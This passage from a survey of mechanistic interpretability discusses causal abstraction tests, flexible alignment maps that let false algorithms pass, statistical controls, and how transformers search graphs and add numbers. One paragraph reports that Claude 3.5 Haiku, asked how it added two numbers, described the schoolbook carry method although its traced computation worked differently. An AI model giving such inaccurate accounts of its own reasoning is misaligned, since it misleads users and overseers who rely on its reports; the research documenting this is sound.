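The noise damaged the addition networks more, but every intervention had an effect in the same direction. Stander and colleagues had counted the success of absolute values as evidence against matrix multiplication. Wu and colleagues explain this success without cosets. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and in their formula the t/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Switching to absolute values therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which lowers the loss of a network that is already nearly perfect.

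The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but its predictions held. This is weak evidence for the account, because networks that work differently pass the same tests.

### Why training finds representations

All three accounts describe trained networks without explaining why training produces them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* partly explains this by proving that, for any finite group and almost any random starting weights, training drives each neuron to a single nontrivial irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate where the two differ. The neuron's matrices end up with rank one, and the output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had measured these regularities in networks trained on S5.

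The theorem assumes that neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU and that the network sees the complete multiplication table during training, and it uses an approximation of the loss that holds while the output scores are small. The proof that the trained network answers every input correctly covers only groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and even there it excludes some cases. For other groups, the evidence is experimental. The theorem also describes each neuron separately, so it doesn't imply that the vectors of different neurons form a ρ-set or that the neurons share the same values, as the guarantee for S5 required.

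The theory and the earlier experiments also differ on which representations networks tend to learn. Very wide networks with squared activations learned higher-dimensional representations more often, because these start with a larger share of the random weights. The 128-neuron networks of Chughtai and colleagues usually learned the sign and standard representations and never the six-dimensional one. Both results may be right if narrow networks have too few neurons for a large ρ-set. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks mathematicians the more general question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

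## Guarding against tests that any algorithm can pass

Stander and colleagues' interventions gave the predicted results even on networks trained to add modulo 53, a task with no cosets to use. A stricter test changes a single variable of the proposed algorithm and checks whether the network responds as that algorithm would. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind this test, a network implements an algorithm if changing the algorithm's variables affects the answer in the same way as making the corresponding changes to the network's activations. How strict the test is depends on which changes may count as corresponding.

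### Swapping one variable

Suppose a task has four inputs, each 0 or 1, split into a first pair and a second pair. The answer is yes if the inputs match in both pairs, as in 1, 1, 0, 0, or in neither, as in 1, 0, 0, 1, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the inputs in the first pair match, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and the answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

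Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that implements this algorithm. In a slightly adapted version, the first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The sum p = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and q = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers compute

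y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)),

where y = 0 means yes and anything larger means no.

An interchange intervention is activation patching aimed at one variable. Here the researcher runs the network on 1, 1, 0, 0 but copies the neurons for B₁, h₁ and h₂, from a run on 1, 0, 0, 1:

| Run | First pair | Second pair | h₁ to h₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | equal | equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes |
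| 1, 0, 0, 1 | unequal | unequal | 1, 0, 0, 1 | yes |
| First run with B₁ from the second | unequal | equal | 1, 0, 0, 0 | no |

The algorithm predicts a no for the mixed run, and the network outputs one, with y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The answer for both original inputs is yes, so the copied neurons can't simply have carried over a finished answer.

In trained networks, a variable is usually spread over many neurons. The researcher needs an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. The intervention swaps the coordinates that hold one variable, applies the inverse map and lets the network finish its run. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a version of this task, no grouping of single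 neurons worked, but a rotation of the activations did.

Researchers usually find the map with distributed alignment search, which trains it to make the swaps succeed. They then measure its accuracy on other inputs, but the map has still been optimized to produce the result that is supposed to be evidence.

### How a map can do the algorithm's work

Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that solves the task differently. It computes the final answer d₂ from all four inputs in one step, which could be a lookup in a 16-row table. It records in d₁ whether the first pair is equal but never uses that value. No part of it examines the second pair separately.

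An alignment map can still find both variables. It defines B₁ as d₁, and B₂ as whether d₁ and d₂ agree, which is correct for every input. To change B₁ and keep B₂, the inverse map computes a new d₂ by checking whether B₁ and B₂ agree. This check is the last step of the algorithm, so every swap gives the predicted answer. The circuit passes perfectly because the map performs the step that the researcher wanted to find. Unlike a probe that does its own adding, an alignment map can also write the result back into the network.

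Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable map exists for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, so no information is lost.
3. In every layer, some activations exist that would lead to each possible answer.
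4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer so that, in effect, the algorithm runs inside the map. Because the activations determine the input, the map can calculate the value of any variable and give it its own coordinate. The spare coordinates keep the information needed to reconstruct earlier variables. After a swap, the inverse map returns activations that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer, and the third condition ensures that such activations exist.

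The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could find this map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps with reversible neural networks. They first used the task of comparing pairs, with lists of four numbers in place of single bits. In networks that had learned the task, rotations worked well in the first two layers and worse in the third, which seemed to show where the variables were stored. This difference disappeared with the flexible maps. In networks with random weights, which could not do the task, the most flexible map still reached more than 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

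The second task was to pick the right name in sentences like the one about Ann, Bob and the keys. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after full training.

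These untrained networks violate the fifth condition, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover. However, an algorithm that copies the first input and computes the answer from it stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it. An algorithm can therefore still fail a test that uses flexible maps, but passing the test means very little.

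### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

More than one explanation can pass even when the maps are simple. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations almost completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. A program could compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and the two methods use different intermediate values.

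Starting from circuits, the researchers found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, requiring its activations to be consistent with the gates that fed into it. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two candidate algorithms against groups of neurons. Both passed every interchange intervention, with 159 perfect alignments in total.

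One reason for these numbers is that XOR has only four inputs, so a neuron's activations form at most four clusters, and there are often several ways to divide them into 0 and 1. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

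The totals overstate the disagreement about algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. XOR is also an extreme case. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, though it stopped falling at about four gates. On a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, a search of the last few layers alone still found 3,209 valid circuits.

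### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which cannot compute much by themselves. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps fitted well only late in training, roughly as the model's own ability improved, while an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage. But linear maps miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated form. Some small recurrent networks, for example, represent a symbol by a vector's direction and the symbol's place in the sequence by the vector's length. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained language model, so this limitation may be minor there.

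But linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests an absurd grammar rule in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones. Suppose the activations have a value of −3 along a direction g for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", but the network ignores g when choosing a verb. It uses another direction, n, and chooses a singular verb if the value along n is negative and a plural verb if it is positive. The value along n is −1 for both subjects.

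Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives, apart from scale, u = g + n and v = n − g. "The man" has u = −4 and v = 2, and "the woman" has u = 2 and v = −4. Copying u from the woman's run into the man's makes both u and v equal to 2, so g becomes 0 and n becomes 2, and the verb turns plural. The reverse swap gives n = −4 and a singular verb. Both results match the absurd rule's predictions because u combines g, which distinguishes the inputs, with the unrelated n, which controls the verb.

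The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature and proves that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever the inputs are far enough apart along the first direction. The proof needs stricter conditions for pure rotations. In the language model Pythia-1B, the absurd rule passed with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

Nobody would put that rule in a catalog, but the same thing happened with a plausible entry, the carried 1 in schoolbook addition. In 27 + 64, the units add up to more than 9, so the algorithm carries a 1. If a researcher swaps in "no carry" from 18 + 11 while Llama-3.1-8B computes 27 + 64, the model's answer should change from 91 to 81. Pure rotations had failed to find a carry variable that passed this test, but the slightly more flexible map found one. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions it used, the model still got 98.8 percent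 of sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before. Removing random pairs of dimensions left the accuracy unchanged on average.

Language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this does not prove that the two dimensions are unused. In a further experiment, a similar map could use the carry signal to change the sum by amounts other than ten. No method of addition would predict this, which makes the match look even less convincing.

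### Complexity, generalization and purpose

A researcher can weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy instead of forbidding complicated maps. As the largest Pythia model learned to choose the right name, maps with only one or two layers also came to fit it perfectly. This suggests that researchers should report the simplest map that works, but nobody knows how much accuracy an extra layer must add to be justified. Researchers had the same dispute about probes and never settled it.

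Researchers can also require the map to work on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their maps for the name task on names that were not in the training data, accuracy was low, even though the maps had passed before. The new inputs have to differ in kind, though, because the parasite features also worked on held-out examples of the same sort. For the comparison of pairs, Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who solves the task with shapes and faces and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. That child should also solve it with arrows. However, the researcher has to decide which inputs belong to the task. A network might use the proposed algorithm for faces and something else for arrows, and the test would then reject a correct but narrow explanation.

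Geiger and colleagues go further and accept the theorem's conclusion. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and if every map is permitted, nearly every network implements every algorithm for its task. In their view, such a match still shows how to control the network, but a good explanation must also help with what its users want to know, usually how the network will behave on untried inputs. Méloux and colleagues likewise consider a pragmatic standard, under which several explanations may be acceptable if each supports prediction or control.

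This view is reasonable, but it removes much of the reason for matching a network to a catalog. If two entries are acceptable for different purposes, a match no longer shows which procedure the network follows. Two explanations that agree on all tested inputs can also make opposite predictions about the next input. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a stricter alternative, which requires an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, but this would take a great deal of work for a large model. Even in their tiny networks, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

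### The risk from a long catalog

Adding entries to a catalog makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also that a wrong one passes. Suppose that 20 wrong entries each have an independent 5 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64 percent. With 100 wrong entries it is over 99 percent. The number of tests can grow much faster than the number of entries. Trying 20 algorithms at each of 12 layers with three kinds of map makes 720 tests.

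The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 entries, each test may have only a 0.25 percent chance of passing a wrong entry, which keeps the overall risk below 5 percent. This holds even if the entries are not independent, as with an associative scan and its parity variant. The stricter threshold means that each test needs more data and a correct entry is more likely to fail. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists methods for this problem in circuit research among the contributions statisticians could still make.

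*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known warning from 2009. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" responses because they had tested many places in the brain without a correction. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where some activations correlate with whether a film review is positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations.

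Dividing the error rate by 20 or 720 would not help with the untrained Pythia models. That correction works only if a wrong entry rarely passes the test, and with a flexible enough map, a wrong entry may pass almost every time.

Researchers also tend to revise a hypothesis after seeing how it failed, without counting each revision as another test. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that scores from a fixed sample can mislead in this situation and proposes error bounds that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops.

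### Controls for a catalog search

The easiest control is an untrained network, which researchers have used to check probes, circuits and alignment maps. If a catalog entry fits a network with random weights as well as the trained one, the match is not evidence of what training produced. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes with this baseline, some apparent findings vanished and others became much weaker. The paper also suggests scrambling only some of the layers, or using a partly trained network. But this control may not expose a parasite feature, because an untrained network may lack the directions that the map connects.

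Rival catalog entries can help expose tests that any algorithm can pass, especially if some of the entries are known to be wrong. The absurd grammar rule is one example, and a carry worth some number other than ten would be another. If that carry passes a test, the same test's result for the ordinary carry deserves little trust.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compared rival algorithms in a different way. The researchers wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. They scored pairs of networks on whether their activations were as similar to each other as to those of variants with the same algorithm. A score of 1 meant that the two networks could not be told apart. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting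 algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. A catalog could therefore include example networks for each entry, which would avoid fitting a map to the variables of a proposed algorithm. However, the activations of networks built by hand may differ from those of trained networks for reasons other than the algorithm.

Fixing predictions beforehand stops a researcher from adjusting the algorithm to fit the result. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. Before running interventions, they registered claims about circuits, such as how many attention heads are enough to carry the answer, and predicted a range for the number of interventions each claim would need. Their procedure confirmed 220 of 223 claims, about nine in ten within the predicted range.

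The minimum number of interventions depends on how hard it is to distinguish the network from the most similar one for which the claim would be false. If each intervention provides an average amount of information D for this distinction, then a researcher who accepts an error rate α needs at least

log(1/α) / D

interventions on average. For an error rate of 5 percent and D = 0.01, this is about 300. Skipping this calculation can be costly. Simple estimates from 100 prompts accepted false claims 38 percent of the time when the true value was just below the threshold. These claims concerned the size and location of circuits, and the researchers did not register predictions from a list of rival algorithms.

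### Repeating the search across training runs

A match in a single network may be an accident of one training run. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends at least repeating the circuit search on resampled data. As a tentative standard, pairs of the resulting circuits should on average share 80 percent of their combined parts. But even circuits that are identical across resampled data can differ between networks. In ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed, He and colleagues found that similarly accurate models used one, two or at least three attention heads for the same task.

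Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, therefore looks for what such networks have in common. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in the activations that is enough to perform a task and whose removal destroys the network's performance. Schiffman finds the core by selecting directions along which the activations vary strongly and to which the output is sensitive. This method does not require a proposed algorithm.

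In one experiment, three small transformers learned to predict sequences in which each symbol's probabilities depend on the previous symbol. Each transformer had a three-dimensional core within its 64 dimensions. The cores were almost perpendicular to each other, but their contents had a correlation of about 0.99 after a linear map was used to align them. The eigenvalues of a linear rule fitted to each core also matched those of the process that generated the sequences.

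Cores for addition modulo 53 showed rotations as soon as the networks could add pairs they had not been trained on, though the frequencies differed between runs. These rotations are consistent with the Fourier method, even though the search that found them was not based on that method. They do not distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, because both use circles.

The same networks show how a removal test can mislead. As training continued under weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. The same number of dimensions was still enough for the task, but the networks had developed so many backup copies that far more dimensions had to be removed before they failed. A researcher who found and removed only one copy would wrongly conclude that the network did not use that copy.

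Schiffman also studied how six pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, choose the right name. Each model had one core at the repeated name and another at the end of the sentence. On new sentence patterns with new names, these two cores alone preserved the models' preference for the right name almost perfectly, and removing both brought it close to chance. A linear rule linking the two cores in one model predicted on average 60 percent of the corresponding change in another, while the second model's own rule predicted 77 percent. When Schiffman scrambled the alignment between the models, the first figure fell to zero.

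This evidence combines repetition with held-out inputs and a scrambled control. It is good evidence that the models share some structure, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. Schiffman concedes that showing a set of directions to be necessary, sufficient and controllable doesn't fully describe a mechanism. Repetition also can't expose an error that occurs in every network. The absurd grammar rule passed in other language models as well as in Pythia-1B, so a researcher who relied only on repetition would have counted each new model as further support for the rule.

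## Recognizing when no catalog entry fits

Controls can expose a false match, but a catalog search also needs a way to conclude that no entry fits. Graph search and arithmetic are useful tasks for studying this because textbooks describe obvious candidate algorithms for both. Small networks trained on these tasks often learn something close to a known algorithm, though rarely the one a researcher would try first. The resemblance is weaker in pretrained language models, and researchers disagree about how to interpret their findings.

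### Reachable sets that grow with each layer

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Each input lists the edges in random order and names a start and a goal, and the network has to output the next vertex on a path between them. They measured difficulty by the lookahead, roughly how many steps ahead a search must go to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

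The usual candidates are depth-first search and breadth-first search, which visits everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. Both explore from a single starting point. The trained networks appeared to search from every vertex at once. The position for a vertex v holds the set R(v) of vertices that v can reach within some number of steps. In each layer, attention picks a vertex u at the edge of that set and merges the two sets:

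R(v) ← R(v) ∪ R(u).

In a chain that runs from 1 to 9, vertex 1 starts with {1, 2}. It merges with vertex 2, which holds {2, 3}, then with vertex 3, which by then holds {3, 4, 5}, and then with vertex 5, which by then holds {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}. These three merges extend vertex 1's reach from one step to eight. This is pointer doubling, except that each vertex stores a set instead of a single destination. Textbooks describe it, but usually as a way to compute a graph's transitive closure (the list of all pairs connected by a path), so a researcher who looked only under "search" could miss it.

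Before checking for this algorithm, Saparov and colleagues altered each attention weight on a given input to see which weights mattered, then changed parts of the input to find out what information each important weight depended on. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges led from every vertex on the correct path to the output. The analysis explained almost all inputs in networks that had learned the task, and it did not find the algorithm in an untrained network. However, it discarded every attention operation that was neither a merge nor a copy from a vertex reachable from the start or the goal. It can therefore show that merging takes place, but it can't rule out other algorithms or heuristics, which the researchers concede may run alongside.

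The trained networks also often merged smaller sets than they could have. For example, if vertex 1 in the chain merged with vertex 2 again in the second round, its reach would grow to three steps instead of four. Training put little pressure on them to merge larger sets, because the training graphs never required looking more than 20 steps ahead, and a six-layer network can look 32 steps ahead if one layer reads the edges and the other five double the reach. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14 but no more. Someone who matched these networks to a catalog entry for perfect doubling would have identified the right method but overestimated how far it generalizes.

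Whether the networks learned to search depended on the training data. Random graphs rarely require a lookahead of more than one or two, and a network trained on them did poorly on graphs requiring five, although its training data included some of these. Training on a balanced set of graphs, designed to make shortcuts useless, led to nearly perfect accuracy. Even with this data, the share of eight-layer training runs that succeeded fell toward zero as the maximum graph size increased, and at 31 vertices larger networks did not reliably need less training.

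Letting the network write out a depth-first search made the task easier, but larger graphs remained difficult. The three-layer networks that Saparov and colleagues trained on this task had enough layers, so lack of depth does not explain the difficulty. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can choose every next step of a depth-first search on N vertices if the product of its number of heads, width and precision is of order N log N. With one layer, the product has to be of order N² for dense graphs. Saparov and colleagues' pessimism about larger models is based on small networks trained from scratch, so it is weak evidence about current language models.

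### One level per layer, with a fallback

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) also studied a network with six layers and one attention head per layer, but found a different method. The network received the edges of a 16-node tree and had to write out the path from the root to a given leaf. It found the correct path in 99.7 percent of 15,000 unseen trees.

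The first layer stores each edge at the position of its lower node and copies the goal to the last position. Each later layer looks up the parent of the current node, so the network climbs from the goal toward the root one level per layer, up to five levels. Programmers call this backward chaining. For longer paths, the network runs the same procedure from other nodes in parallel. It stores the resulting partial paths at positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them at the end.

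Replacing the activations at these storage positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps and very little at five, but clearly changed the predictions for longer paths. This supports the account, because the extra paths mattered only where backward chaining from the goal would run out of layers.

The network also has a fallback that favors plausible next steps without finding the goal. The goal is always a leaf, so if it is still far away, a child that is itself a leaf must be the wrong choice. In the last two layers, attention raises the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. For every edge that doesn't start at the current node, it raises the score of the upper node and lowers the score of the lower node. The current node's children therefore aren't lowered, and they gain from any edges below them.

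A researcher with catalog entries for backward chaining and path merging would have recognized most of the network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, but not its fallback. Their analysis is also limited because they trained the network on shuffled edge lists but examined in detail only lists that start at the leaves and end at the root.

Differences between the two studies may explain why one network doubled its reach and the other mostly climbed one level at a time. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million examples, let every position read from every other, and required the network to handle general graphs. Brinkmann and colleagues used 150,000 trees and let positions read only from earlier ones. Sanford and colleagues had seen a similar contrast in the k-hop task, where networks took one hop per layer when trained on few examples and learned doubling when trained on unlimited examples.

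Graph neural networks can match a textbook algorithm more directly. *MINAR* (2026) describes a small circuit in a network trained to predict shortest distances. The circuit implements the Bellman–Ford algorithm, in which each vertex repeatedly updates its distance using its neighbors' distances. But when a network learned Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search together, the same analysis revealed a shortcut.

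### Looking for textbook search in Llama

Eberle and colleagues tested whether the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters use breadth-first or depth-first search. Their prompt describes a hotel as a tree of seven places. The lobby connects to O and G, O connects to W and Q, and G connects to V and M. The model has to answer yes or no when asked whether someone can get from the lobby to a particular room, such as W.

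For each layer, the researchers took the pair of rooms with the most similar activations as that layer's search step. They compared the resulting sequence with every order in which breadth-first or depth-first search could go through the tree. Steps counted as matches if they came in the right order, even with other layers in between. In the 8-billion-parameter model, an average of 18 percent of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24 percent matched depth-first search. The larger model did not closely match either method.

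These figures are poor evidence that the models do not search. The test assumes that each layer performs one step, so the networks that Saparov and colleagues studied would probably fail it, even though they search from every vertex. A search that handles a whole level at once would need only two rounds on this tree, and the smaller model has 32 layers. Similar activations are also a doubtful sign of a search step. From layer 4 on, the pattern of similarities between rooms barely changed between layers, so the most similar pair may rarely have changed either.

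The scores are also hard to interpret without a chance baseline. If each of the 32 layers were assigned one of the 21 possible pairs at random, about one and a half steps would match in order, which is 25 percent for a search that covers all six edges. Real layers are not independent, so the true chance level may be quite different, but a score of 24 percent is no sign of even a partial match.

The task may not require a search. In all the yes-or-no prompts that Eberle and colleagues list, the room is reachable, so a model that always answered yes would get them all right. They found that the last token attended more to the correct branch than to the wrong one in 14 of 32 layers, and less in three. They suggest that attention gradually moves toward the correct path without an exhaustive search. But the correct path includes the goal room, which the question names and which received most of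 the attention, so a model could produce this pattern by looking up that room.

A failed match is informative only if the test would have succeeded on a network that does run the algorithm. Researchers could check this by applying the same test to a transformer compiled from a breadth-first search program. They would also need larger graphs, some unreachable goals, a candidate algorithm that searches in parallel, and interventions on the activations. *GraphGhost* (2025) traced a transformer trained on shortest paths and found that it did not follow the explicit human procedure of retrieving connections, checking them and assembling a path. This rules out that procedure, but the transformer could still be searching in many other ways.

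### Column addition and carries

The obvious catalog entry for addition is the schoolbook method of adding column by column with carries. The carries can be found in parallel, even though the schoolbook method finds them one at a time. Each column creates a carry if its digits add up to ten or more, passes on an incoming carry if they add up to nine, and stops it if they add up to eight or less. The effects of neighboring columns combine by a fixed associative rule, so an associative scan can find all the carries.

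In 55555 + 44445, the units create a carry and the other four columns pass it on, which gives 100000. A network that writes the answer from left to right must work out every carry before writing the leading 1.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found a partial version of this method in a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers split into digits. The network calculated each digit of the answer separately and in parallel, taking nearby carries into account. It did badly on rare sums in which a carry has to pass through several columns that each add up to nine. The catalog entry fits this network only partly, but it is still useful because it explains where the network fails.

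Many pretrained models don't receive numbers as separate digits. Llama 3, for example, represents every whole number below 1,000 as a single token. To use an algorithm that works on digit columns, the model would first have to recover the digits from that token's vector, and it may have learned a different method instead.

### Three accounts of addition in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J, Llama3-8B, and Llama3-70B. They found that a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs accounted for 96 percent of Llama3-8B's performance on simple arithmetic. In the model's middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough.

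Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all numbers in that range. If another neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 score highest, and a neuron with a narrower range can raise 158 above the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics", which they consider neither a general algorithm nor a memorized list of sums. They sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into types of heuristic. When they removed all neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems to which that type applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less.

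Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, together with Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number a by its size and by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix. It has nine coordinates:

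a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To test this, they ran GPT-J on one sum, then replaced the activations for one number with a helix fitted for another. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the other number's full activations. Using only the nine directions with the most variance, which takes no theory to choose, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, which suggests that nine coordinates cannot fit just any arrangement of the numbers.

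Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the Clock algorithm, the Fourier method known from modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert this into an answer. The evidence for the two input helices is good. The evidence for Clock is weaker, because Clock describes how the model gets from two helices to one, and any method that ends by storing the sum in the model's usual number format would produce a helix for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, but could not isolate that step.

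The third account concerns Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers at the company traced its computation using a substitute model that replaces the MLPs with more interpretable units that imitate them. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits and looks up that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The answer is 95 because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The rough path can be off by several units without changing the answer, and this description includes no separate carry. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1.

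### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what to call the same components. Suppose a neuron receives the wave cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) and activates only when the wave exceeds 0.9. The wave is 1 if the sum ends in 5 and 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, so the neuron responds only to sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic for the last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark as a neuron that reads the helix. With a slower wave, the neuron would respond to a range of sums. The rough and exact paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resemble the slow and fast parts of the helix, although some of the units in that model, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit a description in terms of waves.

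The accounts differ on how the model produces the sum. A lookup table has separate entries, so it should be possible to change the entry for 6 + 9 without affecting 6 + 8, whereas trigonometric identities apply to all pairs alike. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found that the model used the entry for 6 + 9 even in a journal citation, where it had to predict the year 1995 from the volume number. When they replaced that entry with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This favors a lookup table for last digits in that model, but GPT-J may work differently.

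Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that Clock may be only one of several methods in use. In their tests, the helix for a + b mattered less in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Llama-3.1-8B got 98 percent of sums right, compared with 80.5 percent for GPT-J and 77.2 percent for Pythia-6.9B, so the Clock account is weakest for the most accurate model. Column addition also has little support in these models. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a working carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B only with a map that could also produce false matches.

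A bag of heuristics that read a shared helix therefore fits the evidence best, but the step from two numbers to their sum is still unexplained. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. The models discussed here all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may add differently.

### Greatest common divisors without Euclid

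Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is one of the oldest algorithms in any textbook. It replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 75 and 30, the first remainder is 15, which divides 30, so the answer is 15.

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers on this task and found that they followed a different rule. A network gradually learns a list of divisors and answers with the largest one that divides both inputs. It first learns divisors that are easy to recognize in the number base used. In base 10, for example, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits, so a network that has learned only the easy divisors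 would answer 5, not 15, for 75 and 30. Later in training, the network can also learn small primes that do not divide the base.

With a favorable choice of training examples, the networks gave the right answer for 91 of the first 100 possible divisors. Their errors depend on which divisor is the answer, not on how many division steps Euclid's method would take, which rules out a slightly faulty version of that method. A researcher who saw only the score might have mistaken the result for one.

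Charton discovered the rule by choosing inputs carefully and comparing the answers, without looking inside the networks. The rule predicts both right and wrong answers, which makes it more useful than saying only that the networks use heuristics. But it describes only the function the networks compute, not whether they check the divisors one by one, all at once or in some other way.

### Signs of a poor fit

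Errors are the easiest evidence to collect. If a network implements a catalog algorithm imperfectly, it should fail where that algorithm is hard to carry out, as the addition network did on long runs of nines. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested made more mistakes with larger numbers. Column addition doesn't explain this pattern in sums without carries, since 71 + 28 is no harder by that method than 21 + 38. A method that represents size imprecisely would have more trouble with larger numbers.

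A model can make patchy errors even when no rule is missing. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, although they had expected it to fail where few heuristics applied. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

Another sign is output that the proposed account cannot reproduce. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from their formula, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real values. The loss could come from noise in the fit or from a second method. Researchers can test for a second method by checking whether the errors are concentrated on particular sums, and whether the network still gets some sums right after they remove everything the account covers.

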